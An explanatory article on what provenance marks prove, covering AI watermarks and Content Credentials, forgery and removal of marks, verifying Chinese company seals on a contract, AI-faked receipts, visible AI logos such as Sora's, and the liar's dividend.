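# What visible stamps and cryptographically keyed marks prove about where a document came from

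## What a mark on a document claims and how it can fail

A provenance mark is something an issuer adds to a document so that readers can tell who or what produced it and what anyone has done to it since. Companies press rubber stamps and seals onto contracts, signing software attaches digital signatures to files, and AI companies put labels, signed records or hidden patterns into what their models generate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content. Around 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic's explanation of the new mark for its AI model Claude.

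Suppose a buyer receives a two-page supply contract by email as a PDF. In it, Company X offers 10,000 steel brackets at 4 euros each. Page one gives the price and quantity. Page two gives the delivery terms and has a round red company stamp at the bottom. Someone drafted the wording with an AI model. The buyer has never dealt with X and has to decide whether to pay a deposit.

### Three claims about one contract

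A buyer may want evidence that company X issued a contract, that the contract's content has not changed since then, or that an AI model wrote or processed it. A mark that is good evidence for one of these claims can be worthless as evidence for another.

X puts its red stamp on a contract to show that the contract comes from X. The stamp is little evidence that the contract is unchanged, because anyone can replace page one and leave the stamped page two alone. A digital signature is evidence both that the contract comes from X and that it is unchanged. X's software computes the signature from the document and a private key, and the signature fails to verify if the document changes.

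The claim about AI is vague. Anthropic says that its watermark, a hidden pattern in Claude's choice of words, can show only that Claude was likely involved at some point, not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Suppose X's sales manager wrote the contract in German and had Claude translate it. Claude chose every English word, so the contract carries the watermark, although the manager set all the terms. If the manager had written it in English and asked Claude only to correct the punctuation, the watermark would be in just a handful of changes and might not be detected.

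Neither result would show the buyer who sent the contract. The watermark contains no information about the user or their organisation, and a swindler can use Claude as easily as X's sales office can.

A missing mark also doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists reasons a detector may find nothing, including a very short passage, heavy paraphrasing, and a model that did not yet support marking. The watermark is probably even harder to detect in standard contract clauses, because it needs places where several words would work equally well, and such clauses have few. Another company's model may leave no text mark at all. When Search Engine Journal compared providers in late summer 2026, Google said it marked text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI listed images and audio as supported formats but not text.

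Some marks combine several claims. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, publishes Content Credentials, an open standard for signed provenance records attached to files. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes them as tamper-evident, verifiable, machine-readable labels. A single record can identify the signer, reveal later changes and include a statement that an AI tool was used. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), notes that for text this works only in formats with room for metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. The bracket contract is in such a format and might already carry a record, because Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* announces automatic Content Credentials for AI-generated and AI-edited material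 across its products, including Document Cloud, from August 2026.

Young and colleagues also warn that a validated record does not prove that its content is true. If X signed the contract, the buyer would know that X stands behind the offer, but not whether X has any brackets.

### Forgery, removal and transplant

Forgery means putting a mark that passes inspection on content that the mark's supposed issuer never marked. For example, a fraudster might order a rubber copy of X's stamp from a picture and press it onto a contract X has never seen. Papers on text watermarks often call the equivalent attack spoofing. *MarkSec* (2026), an evaluation of attacks on such watermarks, defines spoofing as generating text that the watermark detector accepts but the real marking process did not produce.

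Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, state precisely what it would take to rule this out. A watermark is unforgeable if, for every efficient attacker without the key,

Pr[ Detect_k(x) > τ and x ∉ Q ] ≤ negl(λ)

The attacker submits a text x. Detect_k(x) is the score the detector computes for x with the key k, and τ is the score a text must exceed to pass. Q is the set of texts the attacker obtained from the genuine marked model, and returning one of those does not count as a win. The term on the right is a probability that shrinks faster than any polynomial as the security parameter λ (roughly, the length of the key) grows. However many genuine samples the attacker manages to collect, they have practically no chance of producing a new text that passes. According to the same paper, many existing watermarks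 do not meet this standard because their designers gave priority to other properties, such as surviving a paraphrase.

Removal means making a marked document pass as unmarked, which can happen without bad intent. If X's sales manager takes a screenshot of the contract to send it by phone, the screenshot lacks the PDF's Content Credential. Text watermarks are harder to lose this way because they are part of the wording. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing at least partly, but not a rewrite of every word. The effects of ordinary handling accumulate, though, and *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) argues that tests should follow a text through repeated summarising and cleaning instead of stopping after one attack.

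*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) defines removal as slightly altering a marked image until the detector misses the mark, and forgery as slightly altering an unmarked image until the detector reports one.

Transplant means copying a genuine mark from one document to another, or altering a document that already carries one. For example, a fraudster might cut the red stamp out of a scanned invoice from X and paste it onto the contract, or a dishonest buyer might change 4 euros to 3 on page one and leave X's stamp on page two.

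Someone can also move a hidden mark from one document to another. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) forged a watermark using only a single image that carried it and no knowledge of the watermarking model. They accurately call this forging, but it is still useful to distinguish moving a mark from making one, because a mark that nobody can make without a key may be easy to move. Young and colleagues explain that if someone moves an image watermark, the detector finds a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture.

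A mark can be transplanted to other content unless it is tied to the particular content it marks, and watermarks that survive editing are only loosely tied by design. If someone changes one figure in a contract that Claude drafted, the text will most likely still test as Claude's. Under Aremu and colleagues' definition, the edited contract is already a forgery, because the model did not produce the altered text.

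### Who wants the mark there

X and every honest recipient want X's contracts to carry its stamp. Hardly anyone gains by removing the stamp, so the main danger is that someone fakes or copies it.

AI marks are different because the person holding the document often didn't ask for one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* notes that Claude's watermark has no visible label and can't be turned off. A user who doesn't want to disclose the use of AI has to remove the mark afterwards.

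A visible label can expose a user who doesn't remove it, as happened in a rent dispute in Dawu, in the Chinese province of Hubei. The landlord's daughter, who represented the landlord in court, promised the judge photographs of the water and electricity meters. The ones she handed in bore the words "Doubao AI generated" (Doubao is a Chinese AI app). Under questioning she contradicted herself and then admitted the fabrication. The court reprimanded her and refused to accept the pictures, according to a Chinese news report, 川观新闻's *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026). The label was in the bottom right corner, where cropping would probably have removed it, so it would have done little against anyone who checked the picture first.

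Other people gain by adding an AI mark to a real document. If X comes to regret its price, it could run the genuine contract through an AI tool and then point to the mark as evidence that the buyer fabricated it. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. In their example, an attacker forges nothing but loads an authentic photograph into an AI editor and makes one trivial change. The editor signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image, but a crude checking tool then displays the photograph simply as AI-generated.

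Programs that guess from a file's appearance whether AI was involved, without relying on any mark, create the same opening. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five of them on slightly touched-up images. Two of the programs labelled 27 percent of the images as AI-generated, and another labelled 93 percent.

A forger can also target the AI company. Aremu and colleagues describe an attacker who uses another tool to write text promoting violence, then adds a provider's watermark so that the provider's model looks like the source. *MetaSeal* (2025), a paper on image watermarks, describes a forger who fakes a creator's work with a valid watermark for financial gain.

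### Visible or hidden, copyable or keyed

Outsiders can fake some visible marks but not others, and the same is true of hidden marks, so a hidden mark is not necessarily harder to fake than a visible one.

| | Copyable: anyone with an example can reproduce it | Keyed: only the holder of a secret key should be able to make it |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Red ink stamp | Printed code containing a digital signature |
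| **Hidden** | Plain metadata tag, such as "Author: Company X" | Watermark in the words or pixels |

A plain metadata tag is hidden only because few readers open the menu that displays it, and anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to make an old catastrophe seem current. Anyone can see and photocopy a signed printed code, but a code computed from one contract will not match the wording of another.

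One item can carry both a visible stamp and a keyed mark. Annie Lab's fact-check *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) examined an eight-second clip of a motorcyclist falling into a flooded pothole in Mexico City. The clip displayed the logo of Veo, Google's video model, and also contained SynthID, Google's hidden watermark. Both marks attribute the clip to Google's tools, but SynthID is keyed, while anyone with a video editor could draw the logo.

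### Keys and false alarms

A secret key is a number known only to its holders. In most watermarks, the same key makes the mark and checks it. Claude's watermark, for instance, uses the key and the few preceding words to choose the next word from several suitable ones, and someone with the key can later test whether a text fits those choices. Anyone who can check with the key can therefore forge with it, so the company keeps the key and runs the detector itself. The detector's answers can also help an attacker reverse-engineer a watermark, which is why Young and colleagues want extra safeguards before companies open detectors to the public. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to selected enterprises, so the buyer of the brackets most likely cannot use it.

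Digital signatures, including those in Content Credentials, use a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the matching public key lets anyone check them but not make them. The free tool at Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* therefore needs no special access and runs in the user's own browser, though it reads only files and does not test text.

Watermark detectors can also flag unmarked text that happens to match the pattern. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that a test wrongly reports as marked. Aremu and colleagues set theirs at 1 percent, so about 10 out of 1,000 unmarked contracts would test positive. Checking for more keys raises the rate. Four independent tests at 1 percent each would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁴ of unmarked texts, or about 3.9 percent, so Aremu and colleagues make each test stricter as the number of keys grows. Image watermarks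 can have far lower false positive rates. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports a rate of one in a million images for a detector that still recognised 90 percent of generated images after they were cropped to a tenth of their size.

Such a figure describes chance results in material that nobody has tampered with, so it does not show how well a mark resists deliberate forgery.

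A mark protects the buyer if forging it takes enough money, time, skill or access, or carries enough risk of punishment, and if the mark supports the claim the buyer cares about. To fake the red stamp, a forger may need only to make an inexpensive copy and risk prosecution. To fake a digital signature from X, the forger may have to steal a private key. Even if an AI watermark were ruinously expensive to fake, it would not help a buyer who needs to know whether X sent the contract.

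## Checking a company stamp on a contract

Suppose company X, whose red stamp is on page two of the bracket contract, is Chinese. In China, a company's stamp, usually called its seal or chop, largely takes the place of a signature. The law firm Harris Sliwoski describes it as strong legal evidence that the company agreed to the document. Hogan Lovells' *China contract boot camp* is more cautious, saying that an official seal creates a presumption of agreement, but not an absolute one.

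The buyer needs to know whether the red circle came from X's seal and whether the person who used the seal had the authority to bind X. Chinese courts now give more weight to that person's authority than to the seal.

### Who makes the seal and who holds it

A Chinese company usually owns several seals. *Execute a Contract with a Chinese Company* (Yu, 2021) lists an official company seal, which works on almost any document; a contract seal, for contracts only; and financial and invoice seals, for dealings with banks and tax offices. Larger companies have more. The *印章及证照管理制度* (2025) of 北京康斯特仪表科技股份有限公司, a listed maker of measuring instruments, also provides for seals for the company's legal representative, board, branches and product inspectors. If a sales contract carries a financial or inspection seal, the buyer should ask why.

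China's State Council, 国务院 (1999), requires the seals of public bodies and enterprises to be round, with a star or the national emblem in the middle. According to Yu, a company's official seal prints in red, with the company's full registered Chinese name curving above the star and its 18-character unified credit code (its number in the public company register) below.

Yu adds that only carvers designated by the police may make official seals, and that the police keep a record of each seal. Shanghai's rules for the trade, 上海市人民政府's *上海市印章刻制业治安管理办法* (1998, last amended in 2018), forbid anyone without a special licence to carve official seals. Elsewhere, filing with the police seems to have replaced the special licence. Under a schedule of penalties from the Beijing police, 北京市公安局's *违反《印铸刻字业暂行管理规则》处罚裁量基准*, carvers must send the police their details within five days of getting a business licence.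 Those who still haven't done so after a warning face fines of 3,000 to 30,000 yuan.

Such rules make it harder to order a fake seal from a shop, but they don't stop a forger from making a stamp image on a computer. Forgers can also deceive shops. In a 2023 case before Taiwan's Shilin District Court (臺灣士林地方法院), a man had an unsuspecting seal shop carve four seals in the names of two companies and their representatives.

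The legal representative, the only person Chinese law empowers to act for the company by virtue of their office, holds the seal by default. CBL Translations' *How China’s Company Seals Work—and are Dangerous* explains that companies may arrange this differently, and that many give managers a contract or project seal so that the main one can stay locked away. Rödl's *China Introduces Nationwide Rules for Electronic Seals* (2025) says, "Whoever controls the seal, controls the company." Shareholders who fall out often fight over the main seal.

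A Japanese company can register its representative's seal with the Legal Affairs Bureau, which issues certificates showing the registered impression. If the seller sends a recent certificate with the contract, the buyer can compare the two impressions, though the comparison is only useful if the certificate is genuine. An English company has not needed a seal for decades. Under the Companies Act 2006, two authorised signatories, or one director and a witness, can execute a document for the company, so a rubber stamp on an English contract serves little purpose.

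### Comparing the impression and reading the name

The buyer can first compare the stamp with one on an earlier contract from X or with an impression on an official file. A different star or a missing character would expose a forger who had never seen the real stamp, but the comparison would not catch one who had a picture of it. The bracket contract came as a PDF, so the buyer can inspect only an image of the stamp, which may have been copied from a scanned invoice.

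Ink, pressure and angle vary each time someone presses a seal onto paper, so two impressions that are identical, even in their smudges, suggest that somebody pasted the same image into both documents. This is a reason to ask X about it, but it doesn't prove fraud, because honest sales offices paste stamps too.

This buyer has no earlier contract from X, and asking the sender for one doesn't help much because a forger could fake that too. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that someone can now use a language model to create a long paper trail for a non-existent vendor. Harris Sliwoski suggests two better options, visiting the company to inspect the seal or sending a Chinese lawyer to confirm it with the authorities. The firm reserves both for large deals, and a 40,000-euro order probably wouldn't justify either.

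A seal's shape and colour are poor guides to whether it is genuine. *How to Identify a Fake Company Seal?* (Yu, 2022) treats a blue or oval seal as fake. Harris Sliwoski says official seals can be oval, some districts have moved to oval seals in black or purple, and genuine seals don't always carry a number. A buyer who followed Yu's rule strictly would reject some honest sellers. When one of Harris Sliwoski's clients received a contract with an oval, unnumbered stamp, the firm told the client to ask the seller for an explanation.

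Next, the buyer looks up the Chinese name and any number on the stamp in a public company database. This catches companies that don't exist and stamps that name a different company from the one in the contract. Yu warns that a buyer cannot sue a company that never existed. Harris Sliwoski also advises checking the company's history, property and lawsuits, since most people who fake a company don't invent a past for it.

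The lookup does not catch someone impersonating a real company. The company's name and credit code are public, so a forger can copy them from the same database the buyer checks.

Neither check would reveal a replaced first page. Chinese companies often guard against this by fanning out the pages and pressing the seal across their edges, so that each page carries a slice of the circle. If someone swaps a page, the new page's slice is missing or doesn't line up. This works well on paper, but in a PDF a forger can paste in the missing slice with an image editor.

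### Asking whether the signatory had authority

The third step is to ask who signed or stamped the contract and whether that person could commit X. The Supreme People's Court set out the rules in an interpretation of the Civil Code's provisions on contracts, in force since December 5, 2023. The law firm CMS goes through the relevant articles in its guide, *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part*.

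Under Article 22, if X's sales manager made the contract within their authority, X cannot escape it merely by showing that the seal was forged or was not the one on file. Without this rule, a company could stamp its contracts with a second, unfiled seal and later disown the ones that turned out badly.

| On the contract | Who concluded it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or unfiled seal | Someone acting within their authority | The contract binds the company |
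| Signature but no seal | Someone whose authority the buyer can prove | The contract binds the company, unless the parties had made the seal a condition |
| Seal but no signature | Someone whose authority the buyer can prove | The contract binds the company |
| Genuine seal | An employee without authority, whom the buyer had no good reason to trust | The contract does not bind the company, which may still owe compensation if it was at fault |

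Article 21 defines an employee's authority. Selling brackets is normally part of a sales manager's job. If X's internal rules limit sales managers to signing contracts of up to 20,000 euros, the 40,000-euro contract still binds X unless X can prove that the buyer knew of the limit or should have known. If a warehouse clerk had instead taken the genuine seal from a drawer and stamped the contract with it, the buyer would have to show that they had reason to believe the clerk was entitled to sell, which the law calls apparent agency.

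Even the legal representative cannot commit the company to everything. Under Article 20, where a law reserves a decision to the shareholders or the board, a buyer who fails to make a reasonable check cannot enforce a contract that the legal representative concluded without that decision. China's Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026) published a guiding case on whether a company had guaranteed a debt when its legal representative put the official seal on a promissory note. If the creditor did not take reasonable care to verify the representative's authority to give a guarantee, the guarantee is void even if the seal is genuine, although the company may have to pay for its own share of the fault.

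CBL Translations describes a harsher rule for companies. It says that if someone steals a company's seal and uses it to defraud an outsider, the company must pay damages unless the outsider knew of the theft. The two accounts may be compatible, because paying damages for a badly guarded seal is different from having to deliver 10,000 brackets at 4 euros each. Still, a buyer who wants the brackets should rely on the 2023 rules and gather evidence of authority before paying.

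Simple documents can provide that evidence. Harris Sliwoski's client asked for the signatory's title and name in Chinese, a scan of the business card and a copy of the business licence. The buyer can compare the name with that of the legal representative in the public register. A letter of authorisation is also useful, unless its only support is the red stamp the buyer is trying to check. CMS considers it safest for the legal representative to sign and for the company to add its seal.

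This step can expose a real employee who is overstepping their authority, or a document from the wrong department. It does little against an outsider who uses a real manager's name, because business cards and licences are as easy to fake as stamps. It also doesn't protect a buyer who colludes with the employee, because under Article 23 a company does not have to honour a contract that the two made in collusion to harm it.

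### Confirming with the company

Finally, the buyer contacts X directly and asks whether it issued the contract. The buyer must get the telephone number or address from a separate source, such as the public register or an industry directory, not from the contract or the emails around it. If the buyer also reads out the price, quantity and date, the call will reveal an altered first page as well as a forged or pasted stamp.

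Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, would have benefited from such a call. In 2019 it signed a promotional contract with people it mistook for marketing managers of Lao Gan Ma, China's best-known chilli sauce maker. It sued Lao Gan Ma when no payment came for the advertising. KrASIA's *Lao Gan Ma imposters see spicy justice* reports that a court in Shenzhen froze 16.24 million yuan (US$2.3 million) of Lao Gan Ma's assets in April 2020.

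Lao Gan Ma replied that it had never signed such a contract and went to the police. The South China Morning Post reported that police in Guiyang arrested three people, accusing them of forging the company's seal and posing as its staff. Sixth Tone's *Tencent Scammed in Fake Deal With ‘Old Godmother’ Chili Sauce* cites a police statement that the three wanted the online game gift codes Tencent was handing out in the promotion because they could resell them.

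The forgery was discovered only after a court had frozen the assets of Lao Gan Ma, which had nothing to do with the contract. A call to the company's head office before signing would probably have stopped the scheme.

In a smaller case from Taiwan, a letter to the supposed issuer exposed a forged stamp. In December 2023 an appliance dealer had to supply 120 Panasonic air conditioners to Taiwan Sugar Corporation and wanted more time. On the manager's instructions, an employee used editing software to produce a statement that the model was on back order, with the round stamp of Panasonic's Taiwanese sales company. An official at Taiwan Sugar accepted it and applied internally to extend the deadline. After a tip-off, Taiwan Sugar wrote to Panasonic, which replied that it had issued no such statement. The Yunlin District Court convicted both the manager and the employee (臺灣雲林地方法院, 2026).

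A fraud in the Indian city of Ahmedabad shows why the buyer must find the contact details independently. According to IANS's *Gujarat* (2026), police accuse three men of posing as officials of a public hospital and the city government to sell a bag manufacturer a non-existent supply contract. The men allegedly sent purchase orders with fabricated signatures and seals, set up an email account in the hospital's name and held video calls as hospital officials. One of them also visited the victim's office. The company paid 960,000 rupees before it discovered the fraud. If it had written to the address on the purchase order to check, the gang would have confirmed the order.

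Even an independent call can fail. X's switchboard may put the buyer through to the sales manager who used the seal without permission, so it is better to ask for someone in finance or legal. And if X itself is dishonest, it will confirm a contract it does not intend to honour.

### What image generators have changed

Faking business documents used to take equipment or skill. In *Faking Receipts with AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that a fake receipt once required special paper and printers, and later some artistic ability to make it look realistic. Now an AI image generator can produce the whole receipt, including the wrinkles in the paper.

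The best figures come from expense claims. AppZen, which sells software that checks such claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* reported that they made up about 14 percent by September 2025. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) put the share at 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026. That last figure is based on 1,471 receipts, totaling US$148,143, from 745 employees at 174 companies. The average AI fake was for about US$100, compared with US$182 for the older kind made from templates. The amounts were probably kept small on purpose, to keep them under the limit for automatic approval.

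These percentages are shares of the fakes that AppZen caught, so they exclude any that its software missed. They show that forgers have switched tools, but they don't measure how much fraud has grown. AppZen's co-founder says in CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34 percent of the American and British professionals surveyed admit to making a fake receipt with AI. Emburse sells expense controls, so its survey deserves some caution.

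Nobody seems to have counted AI-made company stamps in the same way, and companies usually check a 40,000-euro contract more closely than a 100-dollar lunch expense. The Ahmedabad case is the closest to direct evidence. Police say the main suspect used ChatGPT to prepare purchase orders, confirmation letters and other documents, but they do not say how he made the seals.

AI has probably not made the stamp itself much easier to forge, because forging one was already easy. The employee in the Panasonic case needed only editing software. AI helps more with everything around the stamp. A forger who writes poor Chinese or has never seen a purchase order can now produce a fluent contract and a consistent letterhead, identity card and year of earlier correspondence to go with it. Buyers used to catch fakes by noticing clumsy wording or mismatched logos, and they can no longer count on that.

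AI has done less to make collecting the money easier. The Ahmedabad gang needed SIM cards, bank accounts and someone to withdraw the cash by cheque, and according to police the payments went into accounts belonging to two of the suspects. For receipts, PYMNTS similarly concludes that companies should check the claim against card records instead of studying the image. The bracket buyer can call X on the independently found number to confirm the bank account before paying the deposit.

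### How far custody and punishment deter forgers

Yu says that fake official seals are rare in China but gives no figures. A red circle is easy to copy, so if fakes are rare, it is probably because companies guard their seals and people fear prison.

The Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges revised their guidelines for listed companies in 2025. According to Qiyuesuo's *Two major exchanges emphasize the management of seals for listed companies* (2025), an article by a seller of seal-management software, companies should set rules on who may approve the use of a seal, name a person to keep it and record each use. An employee misusing the seal would then have to deceive the keeper or leave an entry in the register. When the buyer telephones, X can also check the register to see whether anyone stamped a bracket contract on that date, instead of relying on a colleague's memory.

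Custody protects only the seal, though, not its impression. Every genuine contract or invoice that X sends out gives its recipient a picture of the impression, and X cannot keep those pictures in custody. Electronic seals address this with cryptography. 国务院办公厅's *电子印章管理办法* (2025) gives them the same legal status as physical seals.

A company has to rely on the criminal law to protect its seal from being copied. Yu puts the maximum sentence for making company seals without authorisation at ten years in prison, which looks too high. Article 280 of China's Criminal Law sets a maximum of three years, plus a fine, for forging a company's seal, and reserves sentences of up to ten years for serious cases involving the documents and seals of state bodies. If the forger also uses the seal to defraud someone, the penalties for fraud can be much heavier.

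In Taiwan, forging a private document carries up to five years in prison, but actual sentences can be far shorter. The two people in the Panasonic case got two months each, convertible into a fine of 1,000 Taiwan dollars a day. The court suspended their sentences because they had confessed, they had clean records and both companies had forgiven them. The man who ordered four seals from the unsuspecting shop got three months. In 2025 the New Taipei District Court, 臺灣新北地方法院, gave four months to a defendant who had put a publisher's forged seal on two licence contracts, the first of them used in October 2021. These sentences could also be converted into fines. For someone with a business and a reputation, a conviction is still serious and may deter more than the sentence suggests.

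The best reason to ask for a stamp is that a salesperson acting behind the company's back may be willing to tell a few lies by email, but might hesitate to forge a seal and become a criminal under their own name. Harris Sliwoski points out that stamping a document takes a Chinese company about five minutes, so reluctance to do it is a warning sign.

None of this deters a forger whom nobody can identify. If the bracket contract came from a stranger with a disposable email address, the stranger knows that neither X nor the police will easily find them, so whether the maximum sentence is three years or ten makes no difference.

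Distance also protects a forger, though not completely. *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that in November 2026 US prosecutors charged three foreign nationals with using AI to pose as company executives and lawyers, in a scheme that allegedly took in over US$129 million. One of them faces extradition from London, according to Law360's *US Charges 3 Over $129M AI Scam Using Fake UK Lawyers*. Police in two countries are unlikely to make the same effort over the deposit on a 40,000-euro order.

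Local accomplices run more of the risk. In June 2026, Seoul Shinmun's *5억 달러 송금 예정”…미 국무부 명의 문서 위조해 법원에 제출한 일당* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Incheon, South Korea, had detained and indicted a company's head and its auditor. The two are accused of working with an overseas fraud ring to forge papers from the US Treasury, Britain's National Crime Agency and banks, then submitting them to a court as proof of their innocence. If the charges are true, the threat of punishment does not deter everyone, even people well within reach of the police.

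The penalty for forging X's seal helps the bracket buyer only if there is a known person a court could punish. The stamp cannot show that there is one, so the buyer has to check the signatory and call X. If X confirms the contract, the buyer hardly needs the stamp as evidence of who sent it.

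## Reading a visible AI label or logo

Suppose the buyer telephones X, and X confirms the contract. The buyer still wonders whether X has 10,000 brackets, so the sales manager emails a ten-second video of a warehouse stacked with crates. The word "Veo", the name of Google's video generator, appears in the bottom right corner. The buyer will probably conclude that the warehouse doesn't exist. The safety of that conclusion depends on who puts such marks on videos and whether anything stops other people from adding them.

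### Who applies the label

Some AI companies add a logo to whatever their software generates. Google puts the Veo name on videos and a small sparkle on images from its Gemini app. Videos from OpenAI's Sora app carried a logo of a small cloud with cartoon eyes, which moved around the picture.

Social media platforms show their own labels next to a post. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan note in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* that Meta recently replaced its "Made with AI" label with a vaguer "AI Info" tag that links to further details. Authors and publishers can also write that they used AI, for example in a caption.

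Platforms rely heavily on uploaders to be honest about AI content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to declare realistic synthetic content. The platforms usually add labels automatically to content made with their own tools. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn also check uploaded files for Content Credentials.

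| Visible mark | Who applies it | What ties it to the content |
|---|---|---|
| Generator logo | The AI company's software, when it makes the file | Nothing |
| Platform label based on a declaration | The platform, on the uploader's word | Nothing |
| Platform label based on Content Credentials | The platform, after reading the file's signed record | A digital signature, if the record survives until the upload |
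| Written disclosure | The author or publisher | Nothing |

A reader can't easily tell the two platform labels apart, since both may appear as the same few words. Neither label is part of the picture, so if someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere, the new post won't include the label.

### What happened to Sora's logo

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised a visible mark on every video at launch, along with Content Credentials and internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

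Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* reports that within a week, people were posting guides to removing the logo on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes a test of three removal services, each of which took seconds. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated images, told 404 Media this was predictable because the same had happened to earlier generators within hours of release. Removal can leave a blurred patch where the logo was, but a viewer has to know to look for it. Axios also found no logo on videos from Sora 2 Pro, a higher-quality version.

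Less than two weeks after the launch, people could add or remove the Sora logo without any skill. On October 11, Roboin Blog (2025) reported that tools for putting the logo on ordinary videos were circulating, and warned that someone could use them to pass off genuine footage as fake.

Many viewers ignored the logo even when it was intact. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, an analysis for NewsGuard, identified three Sora videos that people shared as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The videos still carried the logo, a small cloud that doesn't warn viewers who have never heard of Sora. Many users appeared to believe the videos were real, and the videos drew millions of views.

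On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gave heavy use of computing power as a reason, and AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentioned the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company wanted to bring it back.

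Sora has closed, so if a video of an event from the summer of 2026 has a Sora logo, someone most likely added the logo afterwards. Old Sora videos are still online, though, with and without their logos.

### Finding stronger evidence than the logo

Because a Veo logo is easy to add, Annie Lab did not rely on it when checking the clip of the motorcyclist and the pothole. The fact-checkers ran a reverse image search, and Google's "About this image" panel labeled the clip "Made with Google AI". Some of their other searches with the same feature failed to identify the clip, so a missing label would have been only weak evidence that it was not made with Google AI. Google's detector then found the company's hidden watermark in a screen capture of the video.

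One copy of the clip showed a TikTok username, which led to a self-described AI content producer. This person had posted the earliest copy Annie Lab found, on June 13, 2025, with a caption that mentioned AI and Veo 3. The logos on the reporter's microphone and raincoat didn't appear to belong to a real news channel.

The hidden watermark and the creator's caption are much better evidence than the logo. Like the logo, the caption is a visible disclosure that anyone could add, but it came from the account that seems to have published the clip first, and someone who had filmed a real accident would have had little reason to say it was AI-generated. The logo was useful as a lead for choosing which company's detector to try.

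If someone had drawn a Veo logo on real footage, the same search might turn up an older copy without the logo, or other recordings of the same event. Neither is certain to exist, particularly for a private video such as the one of X's warehouse.

### Dismissing a real recording as fake

Putting an AI logo on real footage is a simple form of the reversal attack. Even a label added by mistake can cast doubt on genuine evidence. One focus group run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues worried that AI labels on historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

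Legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for the advantage someone gains by calling a genuine recording a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. This excuse becomes more believable as people see more fakes. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) gives two examples from before Sora 2. Tesla's lawyers tried the excuse to distance the company from its chief executive's exaggerated claims, and an Australian politician tried it when footage showed him snorting a white substance.

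Often other people dismiss the recording. Metodo Viral's *AI-fueled disinformation* describes a video of an Iranian protester sitting in the street as armed police advanced. Pro-government voices dismissed it although The New York Times had confirmed it as authentic. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* reports that many social media users called a genuine video of Alex Pretti AI-generated. The video showed him kicking a federal vehicle 11 days before he was shot dead, and longer footage from the same day corroborated it. According to NewsGuard, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to disprove rumours of his death, an X user cited an AI detection program's result to claim that the video was fake.

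These people relied on unsupported claims or on a detector's mistake. The next person could forge a logo with almost no effort and cite it as evidence.

Experiments have had mixed results on how well such denials work. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* describes studies in which Americans learned of a politician's scandal and then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. In one study, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read the denial. When people saw the scandal on video, the denial usually made no detectable difference.

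In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that politicians were rated as better leaders when they falsely called a genuine video a deepfake than when they apologised. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Some participants then read a statement calling the video a deepfake, and others read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video.

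The two results may not conflict, because the earlier video experiments compared a denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the drunkenness. Lying had a 1.22-point advantage on their scale, and they estimate that only 0.20 of that came from doubts about the video. Their experiment is good evidence that lying about a video works better than confessing, but it doesn't show that lying works better than saying nothing.

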